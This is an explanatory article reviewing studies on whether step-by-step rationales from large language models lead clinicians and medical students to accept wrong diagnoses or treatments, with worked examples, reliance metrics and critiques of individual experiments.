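# Do step-by-step AI rationales make clinicians more likely to accept wrong answers?

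## What a rationale is and how overreliance is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a clinician describes a patient to one of them and asks for a diagnosis, the reply usually includes reasons. A rationale is any text that an AI system shows to justify its answer. Researchers have used experiments to defend three positions on how rationales affect doctors when the answer is wrong. Reading the reasons may help a doctor see where they fail. Good reasons may instead make a wrong answer easier to believe than one without reasons. Or the answer itself may mislead doctors more than any text shown with it.

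In an invented case, a 68-year-old smoker comes to an emergency department with sudden pain running from his left flank to his groin. He has a trace of blood in his urine, he had a kidney stone ten years ago, and his blood pressure is rather low. The doctor asks an LLM for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain his findings. Kidney stone comes first, with a four-step rationale beneath it: pain running from flank to groin is typical of a stone; blood in the urine fits a stone; people who have had one stone often have another; therefore a stone is the most likely cause. The first three steps are true, but they leave out his age, smoking and blood pressure. The man has a leaking abdominal aortic aneurysm, which can cause the same pain and is not on the list. If the doctor sends him home with painkillers, she has shown overreliance, which means accepting AI advice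 that is wrong.

### Rationales, traces and summaries

The four lines about the stone are a step-by-step rationale, a text that gives reasons as successive steps leading to the answer. Researchers also call this a chain-of-thought explanation. Both terms describe only the layout, and the text can come from different sources. A reasoning model is an LLM that generates intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. A trace summary is a shorter version of that trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been produced. Any of these can appear as four steps, and the doctor in the emergency department cannot tell from the steps alone which one she is reading.

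*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the trace and show what seems to be a summary of it, whereas DeepSeek R1 exposes the trace itself. In the paper's experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination and supplied the traces, which GPT-4o-mini then summarised. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations of R1's answers. Another group of participants read a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the AI's answer. The last group saw the answer with no rationale. This answer-only control is needed to measure the effect of adding a rationale. None of these texts is guaranteed to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what actually produced the answer.

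### From cockpits to clinics

Concern about deference to machines long predates LLMs. Psychologists who studied aviation named it automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which they could make errors by relying on the automation. The researchers attributed such errors to people using the machine's cues as a shortcut in place of their own careful search for information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it. The emergency doctor makes both errors when she treats a nonexistent stone and never considers the aneurysm.

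Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both errors in 80 undergraduates doing a simulated flight task. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave recommendations that the instruments contradicted on another six. The instructions told these students that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 among students without an aid, and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so an aid can raise a person's total score while making them worse in the cases where it fails.

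The idea moved into medicine with clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an error outside the laboratory, in which a nurse noticed that the screen of a drug-dispensing cabinet disagreed with the patient's medication record but believed the screen. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In an experiment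 by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience.

The nurse deferred to a cabinet screen that displayed no reasoning. So when a clinician accepts a wrong answer that comes with a rationale, that alone is weak evidence that the rationale was responsible.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

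AI advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or rejects it.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects wrong advice automatically gets the right answer. But in diagnosis, a doctor who rejects an AI's wrong suggestion of a kidney stone may still choose another wrong diagnosis, such as a pulled muscle.

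The table has a gap, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set out to close. It does not record what the clinician would have decided alone. If she accepts right advice, she may have judged it well, or she may simply have held the same opinion beforehand. If she accepts wrong advice, the AI may have talked her out of the right answer, or she may never have had it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision. They discard every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the outset, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, nobody can infer reliance from a case of prior agreement. Two ratios describe the rest:

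*Relative AI reliance* = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

*Relative self-reliance* = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Real people fall in between, and their two scores can differ widely. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative AI reliance of 10.0% and a relative self-reliance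 of 85.6% among 223 dermatologists.

The ratios also have drawbacks. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding first changes the task and may itself reduce overreliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's advice appears. Studies also define overreliance differently. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older four-outcome scheme, ten used Schemmer's ratios and two used a third scheme. If the emergency doctor had thought of a kidney stone before she consulted the LLM, and the LLM agreed with her, the four-outcome scheme would count her acceptance of that wrong diagnosis as overreliance, while the ratios would exclude the case. Overreliance rates from the two kinds of study are therefore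 not directly comparable, and a low rate under one definition does not contradict a high rate under the other.

### Why self-reported trust is a poor substitute

Reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice, while trust is an attitude toward a system. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor may follow a system she distrusts because she is short of time, or overrule one she trusts because she is sure of her own diagnosis. Asking people how far they trust the AI is much easier than measuring reliance, and many researchers do it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 healthcare studies measured trust, and 41 of those 57 used self-report.

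Self-reported reliance on an AI is related to following its advice, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two correlated at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation among participants. Following advice includes following correct advice, so it doesn't measure overreliance by itself. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a scale that included trust in the AI correlated at only 0.22 with overreliance and at 0.26 with accuracy. People with higher scores therefore tended to accept more wrong advice but also to make more correct decisions, so the score can't be used to identify who judges advice well.

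Explanations can also change people's behaviour without changing their reported trust. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a simple text classifier that was far less capable than an LLM. Half of the participants also saw which words had weighed most in the classifier's decision. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and barely changed relative self-reliance (71.9% without them, 69.5% with them). Reported trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. Participants who reported more trust were still more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between opinion and behaviour was wider among Skitka's students, who guessed that the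 aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

### Two comparisons and a worked example

To learn what a rationale does, researchers have to compare responses to an AI's answer with and without it. Whether people can tell good advice from bad is a separate question, which requires comparing their responses to right and wrong advice. For example, clinicians might reach the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when an AI with a rationale is right, and in 40% when it is wrong. The gap is good evidence that wrong advice misleads them, but it is no evidence about the rationale's effect, because a bare answer might have produced the same gap.

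Many experiments don't separate right advice from wrong advice, which makes their results misleading in a different way. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 clinical studies. Only 13 analysed right and wrong advice separately, and two measured agreement with wrong advice as overreliance.

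*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both comparisons. Explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Since participants did not reject more errors when given explanations, the gain must have come from cases where the AI was right. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

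An invented example shows how much the two results can differ. An AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. When clinicians see only its answer, they accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Adding a rationale raises these figures to 90% and 60%. In this example, clinicians are always wrong when they override right advice, and they are right half the time when they override wrong advice.

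| Outcome in 1,000 cases | Answer only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 640 | 720 |
| Right advice overridden (error) | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (error) | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong advice overridden, right answer found | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong advice overridden, another wrong answer chosen (error) | 60 | 40 |
| **Correct final answers** | **700 (70.0%)** | **760 (76.0%)** |

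With the rationale, clinicians' accuracy rises by six points, but the number of wrong answers they accept rises by half, from 80 to 120. They also become worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the gap between how often they accept each narrows from 40 points to 30. They score higher only because they agree with the AI more often and the AI is usually right. They would have reached 80% accuracy by accepting everything it said.

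Now let the AI be right in only half of the cases and keep the clinicians' behaviour exactly as it was. With the answer alone they accept 400 right answers and find another 150 after overriding wrong advice, which makes 55%. With the rationale the figures are 450 and 100, and accuracy is again 55%. Accepted wrong answers meanwhile go from 200 to 300. The general formula explains why:

*accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × h*

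Here *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* and *w* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, and *h* is the chance of finding the right answer after overriding wrong advice. With the numbers above, the rationale changes accuracy by 0.10 × (2*p* − 1), so it raises accuracy when the AI is right more than half the time, lowers it when the AI is right less than half the time, and has no effect at exactly half. Two research teams could therefore observe identical behaviour and disagree about whether rationales improve accuracy because one team used a more accurate AI.

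Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If people cannot distinguish right from wrong advice, their expected accuracy still rises steadily as they accept more of it, provided the AI beats chance. The paper also constructs a case in which two interventions give the same accuracy but affect reliance differently. The AI is 70% accurate, and each intervention raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. Under the first, people accept less advice than before, and all the advice they accept is correct. Under the second, they accept 90% of the advice, and the recommendations they override are all correct.

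Accuracy also counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine. In the first version of the example, the rationale adds 40 accepted wrong answers and removes 100 other errors. If an accepted wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as one of the other errors, perhaps because it ends the search for an aneurysm, the rationale does net harm even though it raises accuracy.

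### When errors become rare

The example holds acceptance rates fixed while the AI's accuracy changes, but in practice acceptance rates may change too. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) observed that cockpit computers had become so reliable that deviations were very improbable, which left the pilot with a "classic vigilance task", watching for something that almost never happens. People do this badly, especially when tired. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) applies the point to clinicians, who are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Schoeffer and colleagues cite related work by Dunning and colleagues, in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones.

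Experiments on rationales are poorly suited to detecting this. Palod and colleagues made their AI wrong in four of every eight problems, with good reason: when an AI is nearly perfect, people who believe everything it says are usually right, so every kind of rationale looks harmless. But a participant who sees an error in every second problem has much more reason to stay alert than a clinician whose system fails once in fifty cases. If an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases and clinicians accept 60% of its wrong answers, they accept 12 errors. If long experience of its reliability has led them to accept 95%, they accept 19. Both numbers are far below the 120 in the earlier example, so patients are still better off, but at 95% acceptance the clinicians' check would stop only one error in twenty.

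## The case that rationales make wrong answers more persuasive

If the emergency doctor had asked the LLM to justify an aneurysm instead of a kidney stone, it could have produced four equally tidy steps: sudden flank pain in a man of 68 can mean an aneurysm; smoking raises the risk; low blood pressure suggests bleeding; therefore a leaking aneurysm is the most likely cause. A doctor who read only one of the two lists couldn't tell from its style whether its diagnosis was right. Researchers who think rationales are dangerous argue that an LLM writes reasons for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one, while people take good reasons as a sign of a right answer. A rationale would then make readers accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, built an experiment and a mathematical model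 around this idea.

People are often right to trust each other's good reasons. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, cites work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations between people helped accurate information spread, largely because people explained right answers more richly than wrong ones. A speaker who is unsure also tends to hesitate and hedge. Khanna and colleagues argue that an LLM's text gives few such warnings. They also draw on older research on persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1986 that detailed reasoning can make a message more convincing whether or not it is accurate, and Miller noted in 2019 that explanations both inform and persuade. A doctor who feels she understands why a stone would cause this pain may mistake that feeling for evidence that her patient has a stone.

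LLM text can shift people's views even on matters they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to commonsense questions. Reading an LLM's rationale for or against an answer changed people's ratings, and some rationales steered them toward less plausible answers. These were plausibility ratings, so the effect may not carry over to decisions about patients.

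### 257 students and 3,855 prescriptions

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of a medical school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital in China. Each student answered 15 prescribing questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and listed five treatments, one of them correct. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which chose correctly on 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank. The students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without advice. They were told that the AI was more than 70% accurate and warned that it could be wrong.

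The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half of the students saw a rationale with the advice. Within both groups, some students saw one recommended treatment, while others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% and 30%.

For every question, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five treatments according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, read the advice and divided the points again. For each division they earned

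*2 − Σ (pⱼ − xⱼ)²* yuan,

where *pⱼ* is the probability given to treatment *j*, and *xⱼ* is 1 for the correct treatment and 0 for the others. Putting everything on the correct treatment earned 2 yuan, putting everything on a wrong one earned nothing, and an even split earned 1.2. A student who was unsure therefore did best to admit it. "Accuracy" in the paper means the probability that students gave to the correct treatment after the advice, and not the share of questions they got right.

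In one example, a 68-year-old man had a previous heart attack and a triglyceride level of 5.9, more than three times the recommended limit. GPT-4o assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate. Its rationale compared his blood results with their targets, placed him in the highest risk group and concluded that statins should come first. The rationale also mentioned that fenofibrate works especially well against very high triglycerides, so the same blood results could have introduced an equally smooth argument for fenofibrate.

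| Accuracy after advice | No rationale | Rationale | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| AI wrong, single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 |
| AI wrong, two choices with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 |

Rationales helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as the theory predicts. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In a regression that allowed for differences between students, the loss was 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.6). The other version of the paper reports the same number of students and decisions, but a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6.

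Rationales made students follow the AI more in both of the situations that Schemmer's ratios count. When students first chose the right treatment and then saw wrong advice, their final answer was right 35.7% of the time without a rationale and 21.3% with one. When they first chose a wrong treatment and then saw right advice, their final answer was right 74.6% of the time without a rationale and 88.4% with one. But much of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, because even without a rationale it led students to abandon the right treatment 64.3% of the time.

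Rationales also made students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete confidence. When the AI was wrong, average certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886, slightly more than the rise from 0.890 to 0.922 when it was right. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to order the test that would reveal the mistake.

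Khanna and colleagues expected percentages to make students more cautious about a rationale, but concluded that they made students less cautious. The evidence for this is weak. Rationales lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The 3.1-point loss is not statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two losses, judging by the paper's standard errors. Students who saw percentages were also more accurate without a rationale, and rationales reduced accuracy by about a third in both formats. When wrong advice came with a rationale, students who saw percentages still did better than those who saw a single recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct. Percentages therefore seem to have given students some protection against wrong advice,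 though rationales reduced it.

### The persuaded reader in symbols

Let θ be the correct treatment, *x* the AI's recommendation and *e* the rationale. The model's starting assumption is

*Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x)*

In words, the LLM writes its rationale from what it has observed about the case, and has no access to the truth. Once we know what it recommends, knowing the correct treatment tells us nothing more about what the rationale will look like. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the rationale's average quality, *q*, is the same for right and wrong recommendations:

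*E[q | x = θ] = E[q | x ≠ θ]*

Next comes the reader. Someone who knew the AI's accuracy, μ, and reasoned perfectly would update her odds on the recommended treatment like this:

*odds after advice = odds before advice × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ)*

The 4 appears because the model spreads the AI's errors evenly among the four wrong treatments. With μ at 0.73, the advice multiplies the odds by about 10.8. If the reader also sees a rationale, it multiplies them again by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is the quality she perceives in the rationale, from 0 to 1, and λ is her susceptibility to it. The rationale moves her toward whatever the AI recommended if λ is positive and has no effect if λ is zero.

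Suppose a student gives an 80% probability to the correct treatment, 5% to the wrong treatment that the AI will recommend, and 15% to the rest. If she updates perfectly on a recommendation without a rationale, she gives 36% to the AI's treatment and 54% to the correct one, so she keeps her choice. If a rationale doubles the odds on the AI's treatment, she gives it 53% and the correct one 39%, so she switches. The same doubling would also help a student who doubted a correct recommendation to accept it.

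The average effect in the experiment was smaller than a doubling of the odds. Khanna and colleagues worked backward from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would have justified it. (In their example, a move from 30% to 85%, their formula gives an accuracy of 77%, not the 85% they report.) Students with rationales behaved as though the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues stress how far these figures exceed the true 73%, but students without rationales also overrated the AI, at 83.9% and 75.8%. Rationales added only three or four points, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by roughly 1.4 for right advice and 1.2 for wrong.

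The assumption of equal quality is harder to defend. Nobody in the experiment rated the rationales, so the assumption is untested, and it doesn't follow from the first equation alone. An LLM might write vaguer rationales for confusing cases, where it probably also makes more mistakes. Quality would then be some evidence of correctness, and a reader would be right to use it.

The paper also reports that rationales made students revise their beliefs more, with a larger increase for wrong advice (0.084, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41) than for right advice (0.030). Khanna and colleagues interpret this as a failure to tell good advice from bad. Part of the difference may arise because a student who already favours the right treatment can't revise her beliefs much further when the AI agrees with her.

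### The break-even point

If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of rationales on accuracy, in percentage points, is

*p × 6.3 − (1 − p) × 4.9*

If the AI is right 73% of the time, rationales add 4.6 points and take away 1.3, a net gain of 3.3 points. The gain and loss are equal when *p* is 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, so rationales would do net harm if the AI were right less often than that. The estimates in the other version give a break-even of 52% and a net gain of 1.9 points, although the gain reported there is 3.2.

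This calculation assumes that the 6.3 and the 4.9 stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, and they probably wouldn't. Students who had been told that the AI was right 40% of the time would have followed it less, with or without reasons. The result also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At 73% accuracy, a loss would have to matter about three and a half times as much as a gain for the two to cancel out.

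The break-even accuracy also varies between readers. Khanna and colleagues grouped students by how accurate and how confident their first answers were. Accurate but unsure students gained 3.6 points from rationales when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right at least 78% of the time for them to break even. Inaccurate but confident students gained 14.9 and lost 3.7. At 73% accuracy, the net loss for the accurate, unsure group is only 0.7 points, well within what chance could produce, although the paper emphasizes the contrast between the groups. A regression also did not find that wrong advice with a rationale hurt accurate students significantly more than inaccurate ones.

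### Showing rationales selectively

Khanna and colleagues propose that AI systems should sometimes withhold their rationales. One rule is to show a rationale only when the AI is highly confident. Another is to show rationales only to less competent users, who have more to gain from correction. They report a gain of 4.4 points for the confidence rule and 4.7 for the competence rule, compared with 3.3 for showing rationales to everyone.

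These comparisons are misleading because the gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points are averages over only the cases where a rationale appears. The confidence rule would show a rationale in 52% of cases, so its gain across all cases is about 2.3 points. The competence rule would show rationales to half of the users, for a gain of about 2.4 points. By the paper's own estimates, both rules do worse than showing everyone a rationale.

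Withholding a rationale raises accuracy only where the AI is right less often than the break-even point of 44%. GPT-4o's confidence was little help in finding such cases. Its high-confidence advice was right 74.4% of the time, so the rest was right about 72% of the time, still far above the break-even point. Withholding rationales when confidence is low could work with an AI whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy. But if confidence scores could identify answers that were probably wrong, it would seem better to withhold those answers or warn the doctor about them than to remove only the rationales.

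The paper also converts its results into money, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. It values rationales for everyone at $1.82 billion a year and the competence rule at $2.59 billion. Its stated formula gives a hundred times as much. For the first figure, 3.3% of 500 million is 16.5 million errors, which comes to $181.5 billion at $11,000 each. The estimate would be untrustworthy even with the arithmetic corrected, because the cost per error is an assumption and a shift in belief on an exam question doesn't show that a misdiagnosis was averted.

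### From students to doctors

The paper often calls its participants physicians, but they were all students, with an average age of about 25. It also calls their decisions diagnostic, although they were choosing a drug from a list of five. A doctor in an emergency department has no list guaranteed to contain the right answer. Unlike the students, she can also examine the patient again, order a scan or ask a colleague.

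The students were probably more careful than working doctors would be, because they earned money for each accurate judgement and had to commit to an opinion before seeing the advice. Khanna and colleagues argue that doctors short of time would be more susceptible, and that their results therefore understate the problem. They had no practising doctors in the experiment to test this, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which LLM explanations of wrong answers cut laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

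### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, measured the quality of the explanations. In it, 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, and 20 with both. The written explanations came from a specialised image model that was trained on radiology reports and was much less capable than a modern LLM.

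When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and heat maps together. Kayser and colleagues report a clear harm from text compared with no explanation in a narrower set of cases. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation contained relatively accurate information, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. In the kidney-stone rationale, too, true statements lead to a false conclusion. Across all images, including those with correct advice, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

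On average, participants still liked the text best and heat maps least. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, even though the same model produced the suggestions for both.

The study also tests Khanna and colleagues' assumption that reasons for right and wrong answers are equally good. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, and explanations of wrong suggestions scored much lower. But participants, none of whom were specialist radiologists, made little use of this difference when they read text alone. Even when the advice was right and the explanation contained many errors, they agreed with the AI more often with text than with a heat map. These results weaken the assumption but not the conclusion, since a poor rationale is as persuasive as a good one to a reader who can't see what is wrong with it. Readers who could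 see the faults would be better protected, so the theory depends on who is reading.

### Misleading explanations for novices

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students and concludes that wrong explanations harm novices more than right ones help. The details below come from *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial. The students had finished their basic courses but not started their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, in three groups of 37 that received no explanations, correct ones or misleading ones. An AI generated both kinds of explanation, which were similar in length and format. The misleading ones were deliberately plausible but wrong, and often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

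| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that matched the misleading explanation's answer | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The confidence figures support the theory well. Explanations raised students' confidence by nearly the same amount whether they were right or wrong. Among students given misleading explanations, confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

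The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Students given misleading explanations answered wrongly 91% of the time, and 70% of those errors were the answer the explanation promoted, so they chose the promoted answer about 64% of the time. Students given correct explanations chose the correct answer only 23% of the time, though the two rates should be similar if right and wrong reasons were equally persuasive. Perhaps the correct explanations didn't make the answer as obvious, or the false ones were more convincing because the study's design required them to be plausible. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted answer, compared with 42% on the questions with less persuasive ones.

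The trial also can't isolate the effect of a rationale. One group without explanations served as the comparison for both of the others, and it couldn't have seen both the correct and the misleading answers on their own. Some of the harm may therefore have come from being pointed to a wrong option rather than from the explanation. The participants were all novices, and the explanations were either wholly right or wholly wrong, so the trial is better evidence that beginners can be misled than of what LLM rationales do in practice.

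### Persuasive wording, numbered steps and a contrary result

Plain reasons may be as misleading as a deliberate attempt to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested how 14 AI models judged whether answers were correct, with and without explanations. With an ordinary explanation, the models rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 13.8 points with numbered, step-by-step explanations, about one point more, and 12.5 with explanations written to persuade. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more answers when they saw explanations. AI judges are only a rough guide to how doctors behave, but the comparison isolates the effect of the text.

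*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in people. Explanations increased their reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones and did not improve their average accuracy. Fewer participants outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the reverse with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Compared with the answer alone, LLM explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. The model of Khanna and colleagues can't produce this result, because exp(λ*q*) can only push a reader toward the AI's answer. Some participants must have found something in the explanations that counted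 against that answer. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas a student who reads that statins should come first has to know already whether that is true. That difference may explain the LSAT result, but it doesn't obviously explain why radiologists in another experiment were most accurate with step-by-step rationales.

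## The case that rationales help clinicians catch errors

People who defend rationales argue that an expert can compare each step with the patient and with what she already knows, so a bad step can expose a bad answer. Suppose the LLM had added a fifth line to its case for a kidney stone, that the patient's blood pressure is normal. The emergency doctor could see from the monitor beside her that this is false, which would give her a reason to doubt the diagnosis that the words "kidney stone" alone could not have given her. LMU Klinikum (2026), a Munich hospital whose radiologists helped run the main experiment on this question, likewise says that step-by-step explanations make an AI's assumptions visible and help doctors evaluate its advice critically.

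The argument requires wrong answers to have faulty reasoning behind them, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) compared LLM reasoning about complex respiratory cases with what a doctor must do for each suspected disease, such as checking key evidence and ruling out alternatives. They concluded that many wrong diagnoses stem from earlier failures in the reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning is better than the answer. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) studied 200 reasoning traces from 40 rare cases and reported a 68.6% mismatch, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. A doctor who read such a trace might find a diagnosis she would have missed by reading only the answer. But Ajmal M. and colleagues also warn that fluent explanations can look clinically convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

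### Answers that a reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit. With only that answer, the reader must either solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

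They judge explanations by whether they produce complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Perfect checking would guarantee at least a tie with the better of the two. In the accuracy formula given earlier, a reader who can always verify the answer accepts all right advice (*r* = 1) and no wrong advice (*w* = 0), which leaves

*accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h*

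If a reader can recognise the AI's right answers, her accuracy with its advice is never below the AI's accuracy or her own when she works alone. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% with advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time.

Explanations rarely let people verify an AI's answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier results on AI explanations and judged that the explanation enabled verification in only five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

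Their theory only partly supports the case for medical rationales, because they list medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually do not permit verification. An AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, as with the kidney stone, or a bad reason for a right one, and a reader who spots the bad reason may then reject a good answer. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case that most of the study's human analysts got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, named the right condition, but its reasoning was incoherent and could not support the diagnosis, so a doctor who rejected every poorly reasoned answer would have rejected a correct diagnosis.

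Finding an error in a rationale also may not show that the diagnosis is wrong. If a route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. Similarly, a false statement about blood pressure weakens the case for a stone without ruling one out. Diagnosis is also harder to check because judging which condition is most likely means comparing it with the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing the route to one exit won't help much, because the reader still doesn't know how far away the other two are, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. A step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis is like the drawing with one route, so on this theory a differential diagnosis that gives reasons for each condition should be more useful.

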